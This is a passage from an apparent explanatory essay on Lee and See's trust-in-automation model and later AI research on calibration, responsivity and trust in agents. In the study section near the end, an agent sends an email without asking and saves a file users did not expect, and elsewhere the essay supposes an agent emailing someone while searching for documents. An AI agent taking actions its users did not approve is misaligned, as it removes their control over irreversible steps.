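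To detect undeserved trust, designers could change only the appearance of the display and check that users' trust stays the same. This would complement Jacovi and colleagues' test, in which trust should fall when the automation gets worse. If a design failed both tests, its users' trust would depend on how the display looks rather than how well the automation works.

### A similar list in European law

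Article 13 of the EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems to supply information similar to that in the worked design. Their instructions for use must include the system's intended purpose, its level of accuracy and, where applicable, information that helps the organisation using it to interpret its output. The first two correspond to Lee and See's purpose and performance. The third is only loosely related to process, since someone can learn what a score means without learning how the system calculates it. The Act does not cite Lee and See, so the similarity is not evidence that their model influenced it.

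The EU has postponed these requirements for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). Even then, the instructions will go to the organisation that uses the system. A hospital could receive a full account of an AI system's accuracy while its doctors see only a score on a screen.

### Assistants without a single function

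The guidance assumes that a designer can say what the automation is for. A cruise control manufacturer can complete every row of the worked design, but the developer of a general-purpose language model would have trouble with all of them. A single success rate would average over very different tasks, so it would not apply to a user with a different mix of tasks. If the stated purpose is to help with whatever the user asks, it sets no limit that she could notice she had crossed. The model's process is also too complex to display.

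A confidence display seems more promising, and a language model can express its confidence in words. The words are useful only if they vary with accuracy. Suppose an assistant gives 100 answers, 10 of them wrong, and marks 20 as uncertain. If 8 of the 10 errors are among the marked answers, a user who checks only those will find most of the errors. If the assistant marks 20 at random, the user can expect to find only 2 errors and may trust the other 80 answers too much.

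Fröhlich and colleagues note that even well-educated adults struggle with simple questions about probability. Verbal labels such as "low uncertainty" can also mislead, and people may decide differently depending on whether the wording is positive or negative. An assistant that writes "I'm not sure" sounds like a modest colleague, so Lee and See's advice to evaluate human-like features applies to the phrase. A user might trust the assistant more because it seems honest, even if the phrase does little to predict its errors.

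Developers could make the guidance easier to apply by splitting a general assistant into separate tools. A tool for finding legal cases, for example, could have its own error record and a list of the countries whose courts it covers. A lawyer could then judge that tool without relying on her experience of the assistant's translations, though she would lose the convenience of asking for everything in one place.

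## How AI research has used and revised the model

Lee and See's review is still a standard reference in research on trust in AI, although its guidance is hard to apply to general-purpose assistants. Researchers have borrowed its definition of trust, its three bases and its idea of calibration. They have used its discussion of context less, and some now think calibration is the wrong goal.

### What researchers took and what they left

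Research on trust in AI has grown quickly. In *Twenty-Four Years of Empirical Research on Trust in AI*, Benk, Kerstan and colleagues (2023) report that a Google Scholar search for "trust in AI" returned 157 results for all years up to 2017 and 7,310 for 2021 to 2023. Lee and See's definition suited this work because, as Scharowski and colleagues note, it can apply to anything a person might trust, from a chatbot to a car. *In AI We Trust?* (2019) adopted the definition because it treats trust as an attitude, and researchers can ask people about their attitude towards an imagined situation without observing their behaviour.

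Lee and See's definition is the most common, but many papers do not define trust at all. According to *Humans, AI, and Context* (2023), those that do mostly use either Lee and See's definition or the one by Mayer, Davis and Schoorman. *A Systematic Literature Review of User Trust in AI-Enabled Systems* (2023) found that only seven of its 23 studies defined trust explicitly, and six used one of these two definitions. It suggests reserving Mayer's definition for systems that affect users personally, such as health applications, and Lee and See's for less personal ones, such as information systems at work. That division is hard to justify, since both definitions require vulnerability and Lee and See's opening examples include a plane crash.

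Use of the model varies by field. Baltes and colleagues found that nine of 24 papers on human-computer interaction referred to Lee and See's model, and eight drew on Mayer's. Their table of 25 information systems papers lists three for Lee and See and eight for Mayer. In software engineering, only one of 13 papers cited Mayer's definition, and most of the others used their own definition or none.

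Baltes and colleagues write that researchers mostly cite Lee and See's 2004 review for calibration, resolution and specificity, although it also contains a model of context and of how people process information. They give no count to support this, and many papers cite the review for performance, process and purpose. But Benk and colleagues, who analysed 1,156 empirical articles, likewise found that the field lacks theoretical models adapted to particular contexts.

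Some AI researchers have revised Lee and See's ideas. Mehrotra and colleagues reviewed 65 papers on appropriate trust, in which "calibrated trust" was the most common term (16 papers), followed by "appropriate reliance" (8) and "warranted trust" (6). They define trust as appropriate when a person's belief about a system's trustworthiness equals its actual trustworthiness. This definition makes trust easier to compare with trustworthiness, but it treats trust as a belief, whereas Lee and See treated it as an attitude.

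Hoff and Bashir's 2015 model, which McGrath and colleagues summarise, is the best-known attempt to develop the part of Lee and See's model about context. It divides trust into three layers. Dispositional trust is a person's general tendency to trust automation, situational trust depends on circumstances such as workload, risk and self-confidence, and learned trust comes from experience of how well the system performs. Hoff and Bashir treat workload and self-confidence as causes of trust, whereas Lee and See mostly keep them separate from it.

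### How evidence of trustworthiness reaches the user

In Lee and See's loop, users form beliefs about the automation through a display. Liao and Sundar expand this stage into a model named MATCH after its parts: model attributes, affordances, trustworthiness cues and heuristics. They apply it to an imaginary app that suggests diagnoses to patients and sends those diagnoses to the patients' doctors for checking.

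1. The AI model behind the app has attributes that make it more or less trustworthy. Liao and Sundar call them ability, intention benevolence and process integrity, and base them on performance, purpose and process.
2. Patients cannot observe these attributes directly. They see cues, such as a suggested diagnosis, an accuracy figure or a polished screen. The features of the app that provide cues are its affordances, which include its output, the information it gives about itself and the ways people can interact with it.
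3. A patient may examine a cue carefully or apply a heuristic, a rule of thumb such as "a system that explains itself must be competent".
4. She then forms a judgement of trust, which may or may not match the model's attributes.

A good cue in this model has to meet three conditions. The system's makers must use it truthfully, it must be relevant to the AI's trustworthiness, and it must lead the intended users to well-calibrated trust. The last condition depends on the user. Suppose people trust a medical app more when it agrees with their own guess. That is a poor rule for a patient who knows little medicine, but it could be reasonable for her doctor, whose guesses are usually good. Testing the app only on doctors would therefore not reveal the problem for patients.

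Liao and Sundar also want the industry to prefer "expensive" cues, which take time or money to produce, because they should be harder to fake. They borrow the idea from evolutionary theories of signalling, in which a signal is reliable if only an individual with the advertised quality can produce it. Not all of their examples meet that test. A rich company with a bad model can pay for an attractive explanation screen as easily as a rich company with a good one. But the bad model should fail a demanding independent audit however much the company spends. A reliable cue therefore has to be harder for a bad system to obtain than for a good one, and a high price alone does not ensure this. Liao and Sundar acknowledge that expensive cues could also put small companies at a disadvantage.

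### Trust as something a team manages

MATCH covers the steps from a cue to one person's judgement. CHAI-T, a framework McGrath and colleagues proposed in 2024, covers people who work repeatedly with an AI system towards a shared objective, with the people and the system each contributing something the other lacks. One of their examples is a team that watches a radio telescope for anomalies.

The framework takes its structure from research on human teams. Its inputs are the characteristics of the people, the technology and the setting. These affect trust through team processes, such as planning, monitoring one another's work and coordinating actions, and trust also affects those processes. The outputs, which might be good collaboration in a new team or good results in an established one, become inputs to the next "performance episode", a period of work with its own goal and feedback. At the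 telescope, an episode might begin when the system reports a reading it cannot identify, and end when an astronomer traces it to interference and tells the system.

Lee and See's loop already includes feedback, but CHAI-T adds the team's interactions and allows the same information to have different effects at different stages. For example, an explanation of each alert may help the astronomer decide how far to trust the system in her first month but help her little a year later. A manager who tracked her trust from one episode to the next could look for what had raised or lowered it. McGrath and colleagues call this active trust management.

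McGrath and colleagues advise researchers to study each team and build a model for it, instead of using one list of causes for every system, because the important influences on trust seem to depend on the technology. Other researchers have identified more than 470 possible influences on trust in AI. A 2011 meta-analysis found that characteristics of people and their surroundings had little influence on trust in robots, while one from 2021 found that both predicted trust in AI. The advice is sensible, but it makes the CHAI-T framework very hard to refute, since a failed prediction would count against the model of the particular team and not against CHAI-T. McGrath and colleagues also warn that processes from human teams may not carry over to teams with machines.

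CHAI-T leaves Lee and See's goal of calibrated trust unchanged.

### The case for a relational goal

In 2021, John D. Lee, the first author of the 2004 review, joined Erin Chiou in questioning that goal. They argued that designers should aim to support "a process of trusting" and not to maximise trust or even to calibrate it. Chiou and Lee, in *Meaningful Control in Human-AI Systems*, develop the idea further, though this second author is Jessica R. Lee. Taken together, the two papers make roughly this argument:

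1. Research on calibration usually assumes supervisory control, in which a person oversees a capable machine and steps in when it fails.
2. Under supervisory control, problems with trust look like problems of information. The remedy is to tell the operator the right things about performance, process and purpose at the right time.
3. Newer systems share work in which goals conflict and each side knows things the other does not. More information will not settle every such decision, and too much of it can tire people and tempt them to leave the decision to the machine.
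4. In shared work, people influence the automation as well as being influenced by it, so the results depend on how the two adapt to each other.
5. Designers should therefore concentrate on making automation responsive, which may matter more than its reliability or people's reliance on it.

Chiou and Jessica Lee define responsivity as the ability to anticipate and provide useful responses in varied situations, and they propose five criteria for it. A responsive machine has what it needs for the task or reports that it doesn't (ability), anticipates its partner's needs (human-centred), makes clear who does what (collaboration), understands its surroundings (contextualisation), and puts shared goals ahead of its partner's own when the two conflict (prioritisation). The criteria are provisional, and the researchers still have to turn them into a rating scale and test it on people.

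The fourth premise does the most to undermine calibration as a goal. Two dispatchers might each work with an AI system that assigns ambulances. One expects little of the system and enters only addresses, so its plans succeed just 60 per cent of the time. The other also tells it about closed roads and tired crews, and its plans succeed 90 per cent of the time. If their trust, expressed as a probability, is 0.60 and 0.90, both are perfectly calibrated. Yet the second arrangement is much better, and calibration alone gives no reason to prefer it. Trust here changes how well the system performs, whereas in the earlier example of the two pump operators it affected only what people learned about a controller.

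### Whether responsiveness can replace calibration

The second dispatcher still has to decide when the system's responses are good. If she reports a closed road by mistake, a system that accepts every correction will send an ambulance the long way round. The system may also be good at avoiding closed roads but bad at allowing for tired crews. She then needs to trust it more with information about road closures than with information about crew fatigue, which Lee and See call functional specificity.

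The criteria for responsivity also create a need for calibration. The ability criterion requires a machine to report when it cannot do a task properly, and that report helps only if the dispatcher then trusts it less with the task. The prioritisation criterion creates a need for calibration that would not arise with a purely obedient machine. Lee and See define trust in terms of the goals of the person who trusts, so if the system keeps an ambulance in reserve for the whole city when the dispatcher wants to send it to her own district, she should not trust it to serve her district's interests.

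A defender of the relational view could answer that a responsive system makes poorly calibrated trust less harmful. The system might detect that the dispatcher has missed a warning and repeat it, or let her recall an ambulance she should not have sent. This works only when someone can detect and reverse mistakes in time. Otherwise, she has to judge the system correctly before it acts.

The best argument for keeping the 2004 goal of matching trust to capability is that it helps designers detect failure. An assistant that remembers a user's preferences, apologises and adapts to her can feel responsive while giving her bad advice. If her trust rises but the advice gets no better, designers who check calibration can see a problem that a rating of the relationship might record as progress. Keeping the goal does mean widening "capability" to include how well the system responds to people, and accepting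 that it depends partly on the user's own behaviour. Designers would then look for the arrangement that produces the best results, including how responsive the system should be, and would still need to try to match trust to capability within it.

Trust between people can affect their trust in AI. *Large Language Models in Peer-Run Community Behavioral Health Services* (2026) describes services in which specialists support clients whose experiences they share. When a specialist explains how she is using a language model and asks for consent, clients often extend some of their trust in her to the model. If the model then gives bad advice, they can lose trust in her too. Lee and See's model includes the transfer of trust from a person to the automation, through reputation, but not the loss of trust in that person when the automation fails.

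### Functions, off switches and stable capability

Lee and See allowed for automation with many modes and for capability that changes with conditions, but their examples mostly involve machines with a known job, an operator who can take over, and limits stable enough to learn. General-purpose systems, especially agents that carry out actions themselves, fit these conditions less well.

A driver may not know when her cruise control will fail, but she knows that it can only change the car's speed. An AI agent may be able to browse the web, write files, run commands and send messages. Its user has to judge both how well it will do a job and what else it might do along the way. If the agent has found documents successfully before, the user still has little evidence about whether it will email someone while looking for them.

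The 2004 model also treats reliance as a choice between letting the automation act and taking over. The crew of the Royal Majesty had enough time to prevent the grounding by taking over, but switching off an AI agent does not undo an email it has already sent. The user therefore has to exercise control earlier, by deciding what the agent may do without asking.

Capability is also less stable. *Eliciting Trustworthiness Priors of Large Language Models via Economic Games* (2026) cites research showing that language models' performance varies by task, over time and with the wording of the request. A colleague's good experience may therefore be poor evidence for someone who phrases requests differently. Baltes and colleagues report the view that models of trust between people may not apply to generative AI, because its output is not deterministic. Randomness alone does not make calibration impossible,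 because users can still match their trust to a steady success rate, such as 80 per cent. Calibration is much harder when that rate changes and nobody tells the user.

### Twenty students and a general-purpose agent

Pochampally, An and Chen (2026), in *Assistant or Actor?*, observed people delegating real actions. Twenty computer science undergraduates at Virginia Tech did five tasks with OpenClaw, an open-source agent that can use files, a web browser and email. All had used ChatGPT, but none had used OpenClaw or anything similar. The tasks used invented files and a test email account. After each task, students rated the agent from 1 to 5 on seven scales, three of which appear below.

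| Task | Success | Trust | Wanting the agent to ask first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find a tuition deadline | 4.80 | 3.90 | 2.85 |
| Write and send an email to a professor | 3.70 | 3.10 | 4.65 |
| Compare three internship offers | 4.70 | 3.95 | 2.50 |
| Plan a two-day schedule | 4.30 | 3.85 | 2.55 |
| Check an assignment before submission | 4.80 | 3.80 | 2.40 |

Students trusted the agent less with the email than with the deadline, the internship offers or the assignment, and these differences were statistically significant. They wanted the agent to ask first far more for the email than for any other task. All 20 remarked that it had sent the email without asking, and 18 wanted a preview. In the schedule task, eight were surprised that it had also saved a file.

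Pochampally and colleagues call this reaction "delegation regret". Users accept that the agent did the work competently but regret that it acted without their approval. Similar reactions were familiar in aviation, where correct but unexpected actions by cockpit automation had surprised pilots. The new term is useful because a record of successful tasks would not reveal the problem. However, it fits the email task less well than it seems to, because the written task included sending the email. One student acknowledged having told the agent to send it but still thought it should have waited for a person to review the text, so asking for an email to be sent evidently does not imply approval of its wording.

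The researchers suggest that students withdrew trust because the email was irreversible and visible to someone else, rather than because the stakes were high. Their design cannot separate these causes, as they partly admit. They also classified the assignment check as irreversible, yet students did not react that way to it. In that task the agent only gave advice and the student made the final decision, so students may have been reacting to the agent acting rather than advising. The email also had the lowest success rating, so some of the lost trust may reflect worse work. Everyone did the tasks in the same order, which may also have affected trust.

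The results are good evidence that trust can differ between an agent's functions. The study did not measure how reliably OpenClaw performs each task, so it can't show that students' trust was calibrated, although Pochampally and colleagues use that word. It also used only one question about trust, so it can't show whether students doubted the agent's performance, its process or its purpose. The wish for a preview fits process best, if process includes asking before acting.

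Many of the students were happy to rely on the agent for part of the task, letting it write the email but not send it unseen. Fifteen of the 20 wanted better previews, and 13 wanted stronger requests for confirmation. A preview may help people catch mistakes without helping them judge how far to trust the agent, as with the assistants that planned before acting.

### The three bases in other work on agents

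*A-SAW* (2026) applies performance, process and purpose to a workflow in which AI agents help to design software. The workflow's measured quality was close to the maximum, but users' trust was not high, and the paper uses the three bases to explain the gap. In this explanation, good output satisfies only performance, and users may still doubt how the agents produced it (process) or what the agents are for (purpose). The quality scores came partly from a language model acting as judge, so a simpler possible explanation is that users thought less of the output than the scores suggest. Asking users to rate each basis and the output's quality separately would help to decide between these explanations.

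AI agents also increasingly have to decide how far to rely on others. *Can LLMs Trust Appropriately?* (2026) reverses the usual roles and evaluates whether language models rely on imperfect partners to the right degree. Calibration of reliance is easy to study in this setting, because an experimenter can compare how often a model accepts a partner's answers with how often those answers are right. Lee and See's definition of trust is harder to apply, because an experimenter cannot tell from the accepted answers whether the model has goals of its own, something to lose or any feeling about its partner.
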